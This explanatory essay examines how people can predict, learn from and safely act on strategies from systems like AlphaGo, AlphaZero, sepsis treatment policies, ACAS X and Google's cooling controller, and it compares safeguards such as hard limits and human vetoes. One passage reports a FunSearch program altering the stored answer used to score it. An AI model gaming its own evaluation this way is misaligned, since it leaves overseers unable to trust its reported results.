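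| Accuracy on each move | Average errors in 100 moves | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49 | practically zero |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A predictor's errors probably aren't independent, because some games are much harder to follow than others. Suppose a predictor gets every move right in half of all games and 90% of moves right in the rest. Its average is still 95%, but it gets all 100 moves right in about half of the games, compared with 0.6% if its errors were independent.

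It also matters which moves the predictor misses. Many moves in Go are close to forced, since nearly any player will defend a large group that is about to be captured. Someone could correctly predict 95 of the program's 100 moves because they were obvious, and miss the five that decide the game. Someone who played by those predictions might be far weaker than the program.

People who know a system's objective can predict some things about its style. AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin of victory, so a person could predict that it would give up points for safety when it was well ahead. This prediction is too general to identify specific moves, but it would have prepared the commentators for Move 167, which they called a mistake.

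In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader objects that someone could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and predict its moves exactly. The objection is correct, so the argument applies only to people who rely on their own judgement. Doing the calculations by hand is impractical, however, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. A person who worked through one position per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

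Running a copy of the system on a computer is much more practical. For example, the adversary that beat KataGo predicted its replies by running KataGo's own network. People can use a copy to see what the system will do in any situation they test, but they still have to think of the situation.

### Fixed rules and open settings

Go's rules limit how surprising a move can be. Move 37 surprised the commentators, but AlphaGo chose it from about 325 empty points, which a person could have listed in advance. The rules also fix what a move can do. A stone may capture other stones or help win the game, but it can't affect anything off the board.

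Yudkowsky calls a system "cognitively uncontainable" when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind or say with confidence what it can't do. Whether a system fits this description depends on the setting. A beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do, but she can be sure that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, she can also foresee a program's strategies, because people who know the game can already play it perfectly.

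He adds that every game takes place on a computer in the real world, so the limits hold only while the program can affect nothing but the game. A noughts-and-crosses program that could reach the internet might offer a bystander money to distract its opponent. That case is imaginary, but one of FunSearch's programs did something similar on a small scale when it changed the stored answer used to score it. The researchers had not listed this as a permitted action, but a program can do anything its access allows.

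A warehouse is between these two extremes. The network that ranks robots can output only a priority list. Nobody can predict which list it will produce, but the planner still keeps the robots from colliding. The consequences are harder to limit than the outputs. On a real floor, a ranking that the rules allow might send robots past a spill or keep one worker waiting for an hour, and the people who wrote the rules may not have thought of either.

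Some strategies would remain puzzling even if people saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a drawing of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. That person might understand cooling a house with river water, but would not recognise the drawing as a solution to the same problem, because an air conditioner relies on physics that nobody knew yet.

Go and chess strategies have been comparatively easy to recognise. Go players know the rules that make a move good or bad, so an expert can study a strange move, try the replies and often come to see its purpose. This makes board games a favourable place to test whether people can learn from a stronger system.

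### What professional Go players learned

Go players have adopted some of the programs' ideas. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver says that players now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable, and that they study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences for top-level competitions.

In a study published in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined whether players' decisions had also improved, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. If the player's move leaves a 52% chance and the program's choice leaves 55%, the player has given up three percentage points. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go players after AlphaGo, explains that the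 program evaluating the moves has to be stronger than the players, because one of equal strength could not tell an improvement from a mistake.

Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after programs surpassed them. The players also made more novel moves, meaning moves not seen in earlier games in the data, and these moves were associated with better decisions after the programs arrived. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to move away from traditional strategies and explore, which may have improved their play.

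*Computers and chess masters*, a paper on how AI has changed elite play, describes another study of the effect, by Choi and colleagues. They found that the quality of players' decisions stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

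The delay is informative because AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public since March 2016. For most of a year, players could study its moves but had no comparable program for analyzing other positions. Once they had one, they could try the move they preferred and see the reply that made it worse. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* supports the same explanation, since it found that people's decisions seemed to improve when they could observe the AI's reasoning.

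A natural experiment gives better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Shin and colleagues compared Korean players who had access to such a program with players serving in the army, who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly. Army life could have held the soldiers back in other ways, such as by leaving them less time to practise, so access to the program may not explain the whole difference.

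The results about novelty are harder to interpret because a move that a player copies from a program's self-play game counts as novel if no person has played it before. A rise in novel moves could therefore come from players inventing more, copying more, or both.

Using a program to grade people who trained with similar programs also carries a risk. If players pick up a program's mistaken judgements, the grader may share those mistakes and count them as progress. The risk is small in ordinary positions, because the best programs are far stronger than any professional. But in positions with large rings of stones, a player who followed the program's advice could earn a high grade for a losing move.

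### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Players who study a program usually choose which positions to analyze, so they may miss its least familiar ideas. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people.

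Inside the network, each chess position becomes a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a matching list of weights that would turn those numbers into a single score:

score = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + …

The researchers looked for weights that would score AlphaZero's preferred line of play higher, move by move, than lines it had rejected. Suppose the preferred line produces the numbers 3, 1 and 5, and a rejected line produces 3, 4 and 2. Giving the third number a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 separates the lines, with scores of 5 and 2. The researchers favoured weights that were mostly zero, so that each list of weights would describe one idea without irrelevant detail. They called each list a concept.

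The full procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions were likely to involve ideas that the program learned late in training.
2. They calculated a concept for each position, as described above.
3. They searched for other positions where the same weights separated the preferred line from a rejected one. These became examples of the concept.
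4. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the examples. It trained on some of the examples and then faced the rest.
5. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games.

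The fourth step removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the fifth removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 remained, so nearly everything the method found was either useless for teaching or already present in human play.

The student programs did better after training on examples of a concept than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This suggests that the examples had something in common beyond being good chess. The novelty test is less direct. It compares games using AlphaZero's internal numbers, so it can show that a pattern is uncommon in the human games sampled, but not that no grandmaster has thought of it.

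The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

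| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but almost half of the total gain came from the first. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. These results also roughly measure how well the best human players can predict AlphaZero. Even after studying examples, the four missed its move more than half the time, although the researchers had chosen unusually difficult positions.

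Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and caution that the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. The examples may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general instead of teaching them particular ideas. The researchers doubt that this had much effect on players who routinely look for hidden ideas, but they can't rule it out.

The study could have included a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same test, as some of the student programs did. If that group had improved just as much, the gain would have had little to do with the chosen concepts. Because so few world champions were available, the researchers preferred to test more concepts and gave each player a different set.

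### Do players now play alike?

If thousands of players learn from the same few programs, they may all end up playing the same way. There is good evidence that people's moves now match programs' choices more often. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes earlier work in which researchers compared each move in 300 years of human games with the choice of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose gradually over the centuries, then steeply from 2017, when such a program became public.

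The timing makes copying a likely explanation, but players can also match a program's moves because they have improved. If only one move saves a group of stones, every strong player will find it, with or without a computer. Positions with several equally good moves would be a better test. If players used to vary their choices in those positions and now mostly pick the one the program plays, copying is the more likely cause.

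Players also followed authorities before programs became strong. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Earlier research by Beheim and colleagues found that players choose some moves partly because the moves are popular, even after accounting for how well they perform.

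Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 to measure how varied openings have been over time. One measure was Shannon diversity, which depends on how many openings players use and how evenly they use them. Four equally common openings give an effective number of four. If one accounts for 85% of games and the others for 5% each, the effective number falls to about 1.8.

The variety of Go openings has fallen recently, but Beheim found that programs such as AlphaGo caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. The decline accompanied a change in who plays whom, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Variety also changed sharply without the influence of computers, when new openings multiplied in the early 20th century and when many disappeared during the Cold War.

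This is the most direct evidence on uniformity, and it doesn't support the simple claim that AI made everyone play alike. But Beheim looked at only the first two moves of each game. Players usually choose among a few well-known corner points at that stage, and the corner sequences that programs have changed come later. Games could begin as they did before AlphaGo and then become more alike from the tenth move on.

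More uniform openings are also compatible with the increase in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. Two players might copy a program for 15 moves, reach the same position as hundreds of other pairs, and then play a move nobody has tried. If many games went this way, openings would vary less even though players might make more new moves.

Uniform play is risky mainly when the shared source is wrong. If all players learn from programs with the same weakness, there may be no one left who would notice it, whereas if they learn from different teachers, some may avoid a mistake that others make.

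### Copying a strategy and knowing when it fails

Learning a strategy can mean repeating its moves in familiar positions, explaining what the moves are for, or recognizing when to play something else. One of AlphaZero's puzzles illustrates how different these abilities are.

In this puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black attacked the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreated to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. White had taken two moves to get there instead of one, but the pawn's advance had weakened the protection around Black's king. AlphaZero could later give up its queen, usually worth 9 points, for a knight and bishop worth 6, and still have the better position.

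A player can copy AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 without understanding that it provokes the pawn to h6. Schut and colleagues report that the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 and loses without it. A player who remembered only that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen in such positions could lose badly by doing the same when the pawn had not moved.

Copying a program's move can also fail in exactly the same position, because the move may depend on later moves that the person can't find. Suppose a sacrifice gives a 60% chance of winning if the player gets the next ten moves right, and 20% otherwise. A player who finds each of those moves 90% of the time will find all ten only about 35% of the time, so the sacrifice gives them about a 34% chance of winning. An ordinary move with a 52% chance is much better for that player, even though the sacrifice is better for the program.

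People can easily find reasons for a move once they know it succeeded, so a good explanation does not prove that they understand it. The claim that Move 37 decided the game may be an explanation made up after the fact in this way. An explanation deserves more trust if it helps people predict something new, such as which small change to the position would make the move bad.

The grandmasters' test measured only part of this. The final puzzles were new, so memorising the earlier answers would not have been enough. But they used the same concepts as the earlier puzzles, and the test had no matching set of positions where the idea looked right but failed. A player could have scored well by learning to use an idea more often without learning when to avoid it.

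Even Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe what the examples of one concept had in common. They suggest letting grandmasters play their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson. A grandmaster could then try the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn still on its original square and see why it loses.

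## When should people act on a machine strategy they cannot explain?

People should act on a strategy they can't explain when it is likely enough to be right, given how much they would lose if it were wrong. They can calculate the required likelihood with simple arithmetic. Estimating the actual chance that the strategy is right is harder, and people in medicine, aviation and industry have done it in very different ways.

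Some management theorists were telling company boards not to abandon intuition and common sense. In the Fortune article *Learning to love the bot*, Kahn (2019) objected that a board following this advice would never play Move 37. But he also asked, "how will a board tell the difference between move 37 and a 737 crash?" He was referring to the two fatal crashes of Boeing 737 Max aircraft, in which an automated system acted on faulty sensor data and the pilots could not easily tell.

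The two cases look alike until the outcome is known, because in both a machine does something an expert would not do. But the Boeing system was applying rules that engineers had written to a false reading, not using a new strategy it had found. A strange action can therefore be a good idea, a bad idea, or a normal response to wrong information. AlphaGo did not face the last of these risks, because it always received the correct board position.

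### How likely does a strategy have to be?

Imagine a company whose software makes 1,000 recommendations. Its experts accept 980 and reject 20 as mistakes. The company tries the 20 anyway, and 12 turn out well. The recommendations these experts reject are therefore right 60% of the time.

Then conditions change, and the software makes more errors. In the next 1,000 recommendations, the experts reject 40 bad ones and 12 good ones, so only 23% of the rejected recommendations are now right. If every accepted recommendation is good, the software's overall accuracy has fallen only from 99.2% to 96%. A system's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it is right in the few cases where experts disagree with it.

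Whether to act also depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the strategy is right. The gain is how much better off the company will be than under its usual plan if the strategy works, and the loss is how much worse off it will be if the strategy fails. Acting pays on average if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

which is the same as

p > loss / (gain + loss)

| Size of the loss | Chance needed | Act at 60%? | Act at 23%? |
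|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | Yes | No |
| 5 times the gain | 83% | No | No |
| 20 times the gain | 95% | No | No |

The formula works best for decisions that a company makes many times, because gains and losses can average out. It is a poor guide when one failure could bankrupt the company or kill someone.

An explanation can affect both sides of the formula, though it isn't a term in it. A good explanation may be evidence that the strategy is right. It can also make the gain larger, because people carry out a plan better when they understand it. Robert Seamans, a business professor whom Kahn interviewed, says that managers who can't explain a decision won't get employees and investors to support it.

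### Where would the 60% come from?

The imaginary company knew its 60% figure because it had tried every recommendation its experts rejected. In practice, people usually drop a recommendation they reject, so they don't learn whether it would have worked.

Even after 12 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the loss from a failure is 20 times the gain from a success, the company needs a success rate above 95% to come out ahead. To be 95% confident of that rate, it would have to see 59 rejected recommendations in a row turn out well.

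A board of directors can't build up such a record, though a Go program can do so in an afternoon. Kahn describes a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, that gave an algorithm a seat on its board in 2014. The firm used it mostly to veto investments with warning signs, and later stopped using it. Brian Uzzi, a management professor, told Kahn that companies don't make enough major decisions to train an algorithm well. They also don't make enough to test one. A board that receives a single strange merger proposal has almost no basis for calling it 95% likely to succeed, however high the software's confidence score.

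### Learned doses for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that sorts patients into 750 states and, every four hours, picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

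The researchers couldn't let a program experiment on patients, so they trained it with reinforcement learning on records of doctors' past treatments. The program earned a reward when a patient survived for 90 days. On average, the policy it learned recommended less fluid than doctors had given and more frequent use of vasopressors. In the test hospitals, patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, but the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Patients whose doses happened to match the policy's recommendations had the lowest death rate.

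No doctor had treated patients according to this policy, so the researchers had to estimate its results from the records. They gave more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote, explains why such estimates are fragile. If a policy picks a single treatment at each step, basic versions of the method use only the patients whose treatment matched the policy's choice at every step.

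For example, if doctors agree with a policy 60% of the time at each step and a typical patient has 13 steps, the chance of agreement at all 13 is 0.6^13, or about 0.13%. In a test set of 3,855 patients, about the number Gottesman and colleagues used, only about five would match the policy at every step. The estimate for the whole policy would depend on whether those five people lived.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the policy in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises one of the criticisms, which is that among severely ill patients the most common treatments have consistently poor results, while a rare treatment can have a high estimated value that is mostly noise.

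Suppose half of the sickest patients die under the usual treatment and 60% die under a rare one, but the records contain only four patients who received the rare treatment. There is an 18% chance that at most one of the four died, which would make the rare treatment look far better than the usual one. If the records contain ten such treatments, the chance that at least one looks this good by luck is 86%. A program that picks the treatment with the best record will then usually pick a bad one.

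Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the program had no data to show that leaving them untreated would be worse. The policies were also unstable. When the researchers retrained them with a different random start for the step that groups similar patients, the new policies matched the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

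Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had restricted their policy to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the policy's advice. This weakens the criticism, but in the other 237 states 5% or fewer matched.

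Jeter and colleagues also found that the scoring method usually rated a policy of giving no drugs above what doctors had done. Komorowski and colleagues answered that, for this policy, the method counted only patients who had received no drugs, and these were the healthiest patients. They added that their own policy used more vasopressors than doctors did, so the same bias could not explain its score. That defence is reasonable, but in making it they concede that the method can rank an absurd policy above real doctors. A high score from such a method isn't a sufficient reason to change a patient's treatment.

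Komorowski and colleagues agreed that nobody should use the system on patients yet. They called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly and said it first needed prospective tests.

Researchers have since tried to make the policy safer without such a trial. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) lists four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. The original policy made three of these decisions less often than doctors did, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. The team then retrained the policy with a penalty for each dangerous decision. Doctors made one of the four decisions at 2.2% of the points in the data, the original policy at 2.0%, and the retrained policy at 1.9%.

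A list like this includes only dangers that experts can name in advance. The doctors may also have had good reasons for some of their apparent mistakes that were not in the records.

In a later paper, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to start one vasopressor, vasopressin, using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Their model recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital. If 40% of the other patients died, for example, the death rate among patients whose treatment matched would be about 35%.

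The study covers more hospitals than the 2018 one, but it still compares patients whom doctors chose to treat differently. Jason Lesnick, a clinician who reviewed it for JournalFeed, called it interesting but not yet a reason to change his practice. His caution seems right, since a wrong dose can kill and the benefit has so far appeared only in old records.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots about a possible collision and tell them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored its development as a successor to TCAS, an older system whose rules engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers modelled how two aircraft might move over the next few seconds and assigned a penalty to a collision, to an alert and to a change of advice. A computer then calculated the advice with the lowest penalty for each situation and stored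 the results in large tables.

The penalties assigned to collisions and alerts can lead to advice that a pilot would not expect. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 10,000 times the penalty for an alert. The system should then issue an alert only if the alert lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. It might not issue one even as another aircraft approaches, because a few more seconds will probably show that no alert is necessary and will still leave time to act.

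Nobody could explain every entry in the tables, so the developers checked how the system behaved. They ran it through a very large number of simulated encounters, looked for unsafe or unhelpful advice, adjusted the model or the costs, and recalculated the tables. They also tested it in flight.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins APL proved mathematically in which arrangements of two aircraft each kind of advice is safe, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They found cases where a version of the system still in development gave advice that conflicted with the proof. A standards body approved the version for large aircraft in 2018.

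The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and it may not cover a pilot who reacts too slowly or climbs when told to descend. Even so, the proof is much stronger evidence than a score from hospital records. Engineers can simulate the paths of two aircraft accurately because they know how aircraft move, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a patient with sepsis.

### Cooling Google's data centres

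A program that controls cooling can try unusual settings on real equipment if it is only allowed to use safe ones. Google gave a program control of its data center cooling in stages. In 2016 it introduced a system that recommended settings for fans and other cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. In 2018 Google let a new version change the settings itself.

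Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe what the newer system does every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence, and any that break safety limits set by the operators.
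4. It chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. A separate control system in the building checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

Operators can take back control at any time, and the building then returns to its ordinary rules. It also returns to them automatically if the program breaks a limit.

Even within these limits, the system surprised people. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said it was "amazing" to see the system use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Operators had also learned from the earlier system to spread the work over more machines.

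The operators could try colder water without first knowing why it would help, because the limits meant that a bad setting would mostly waste electricity, and the energy meters would soon show it. If a bad setting wastes about as much as a good one saves, the program has to be right only a little more than half the time to save electricity overall.

The limits also reduced the savings. Gamble and Gao say Google deliberately accepted this for safety, keeping the system within a narrower range than it could have used. The system saved about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. These are company figures and may not be directly comparable with the earlier 40%, so the difference doesn't show how much the limits reduced savings.

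### When do human overrides help?

An override helps when the person has information that the system lacks. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined overrides in warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on average this made packing slower.

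The researchers distinguish two reasons workers depart from the instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the software doesn't, for example that an item is bent and no longer fits the box, and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items would fit only if packed like a jigsaw puzzle.

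Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box, and changed the software's instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to make workers follow the original ones. In a randomised experiment, workers switched boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the old software, and packing those packages took 4.5% less time on average.

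The old software used box space well in theory but didn't account for how people pack. Many of the overrides were therefore evidence of a flaw in its objective. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if Alibaba had banned overrides. A ban would also have stopped the useful ones.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers improved on a model's forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. They made the forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. For example, a manager may know that a road closure will keep customers away next week, but may also raise a forecast to please a supplier.

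Habit can cause bad overrides too. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment with a system that tells store managers when to reorder stock and how much to buy. Managers kept delaying orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it did not recommend. New information is unlikely to explain both habits.

A company can learn which overrides to encourage by asking people to record why they overrode the system and later checking the results. "The sensor is broken" is a reason to override even a very reliable system, because the system is then working from wrong data. "We have never done it this way" is weak evidence on its own, because it applies to good unfamiliar strategies like Move 37 as well as to mistakes.

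### Doctors with imperfect advice

People can still make bad decisions when they get good advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) write that algorithmic assistants "again and again fail to improve human decisions", and that their designers often focus on predicting outcomes rather than on how people will use the predictions.

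In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measured both the quality of a model's advice and its effect on treatment decisions. The model finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' care and recommends the treatment with the fewest deaths among them. On records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored higher overall than the doctors' original decisions. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case where doctors would most want help, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

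The researchers then asked 228 critical care physicians in the United States to choose treatments for six complex cases described in writing. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without the model's help. For the others, the model recommended one treatment, listed several options to consider, or listed options to avoid. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the model's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had their highest rating for that case.

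| Type of advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They did better than physicians who got no advice too, but that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the advice helped.

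The physicians often used a recommendation as a starting point. When the advice was poor, they tended to choose a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressors. These plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the advice. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", as if someone were watching.

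Physicians also showed signs of over-reliance. Those who received the model's advice chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice.

The experiment is a better test of whether doctors can resist bad advice than of whether they can recognise a good idea that experts reject. The five specialists' ratings determined which advice counted as good, so if the model had found a medical equivalent of Move 37, they would probably have rated it a mistake. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that expert ratings are an imperfect substitute for patients' survival. But nobody can observe how a patient would have done under a treatment they didn't receive, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also notes. Only a trial that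 assigns treatments to real patients could settle whether an idea that experts reject works, and the idea would first have to look safe enough to try.

### What each safeguard catches and costs

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checking | Results that fail a test outside the system | Errors in the test's own assumptions | Building a reliable test |
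| Hard limits | Actions outside a safe range | Bad choices inside the range | Good options outside the range |
| Staged trials | Differences between simulation and reality | Rare or slow harm | Time, and some real failures |
| Readable solutions | Faults that people can see in the rule | Effects nobody thinks to work out | Possibly some performance |
| Human veto | Errors that depend on information only people have | Mistakes that look sensible | Attention, and good ideas that people reject |

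When people can reliably check a machine's strategy, independent checking is the best choice because it makes an explanation almost unnecessary, as with AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying grids of numbers. Scoring a treatment strategy against old hospital records is a much weaker check, because the score depends on assumptions about patients who received other treatments.

**Hard limits** work without anyone having to judge whether a strategy is clever. Electronics360's *Orchestrating the autonomous warehouse* (2026) reports that most warehouses using reinforcement learning keep their safety rules in fixed code that the learned part can't override. The robots may take a strange route, but they still have to stop for an obstacle. These limits prevent only the harms they cover, so a rule against collisions won't prevent strained backs at the picking stations.

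**Staged trials** reduce losses while people are still finding out whether a strategy is good. Suppose a company with 50 warehouses has a routing plan with a 60% chance of being right. Adopting it everywhere at once would gain $1 million if the plan is right and lose $20 million if it is wrong, for an average loss of $7.4 million (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4).

If the company first tries the plan in one warehouse, a failure costs only 0.4 million. The trial loses about 0.15 million on average, but if it reliably shows whether the plan works, the company has a 60% chance of going on to gain 0.98 million in the other 49 warehouses. The trial and rollout together then gain about 0.44 million on average, even though nobody could explain the plan and it was too risky to adopt outright.

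The calculation assumes that problems show up during the trial and that they would be the same in other buildings. A two-week trial in spring could miss injuries that take months to develop, jams that happen only before Christmas, or a rare weakness like KataGo's trouble with rings. Even staged test flights, like those that followed AlphaDogfight, would reveal such a weakness only if someone looked for it.

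People can work out what a readable solution, such as AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, would do in cases that have not happened yet. Being readable did not make that formula perform worse, but nobody has found a short formula that plays Go as well as a network. People can gain part of the benefit of a readable solution later if they learn the idea behind a strategy, as professionals did with some of AlphaGo's moves.

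A human veto is useful mainly when losses are large. In the example with 12 good and 8 bad recommendations, vetoing all 20 gives up 12 gains and prevents 8 losses. If gains and losses are equal in size, the veto leaves the company worse off by four gains. If each loss is 20 times as large as a gain, the veto saves the company a net amount equal to 148 gains.

People also need time and attention to veto a machine's decision. A doctor may have several minutes to reconsider a dose, but nobody can review a new plan for a hundred robots every few seconds. Operators at Google asked for automatic control because they found that carrying out the cooling recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision. They could still switch the automatic control off, but they no longer approved each setting.

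Several safeguards can catch many more dangerous actions than one can, provided they don't fail for the same reason. If a limit stops 90% of dangerous actions and a person catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But if the person and the program rely on the same faulty sensor reading, both may approve the same bad action. In that case, adding a second sensor would help more than requiring a second approval.
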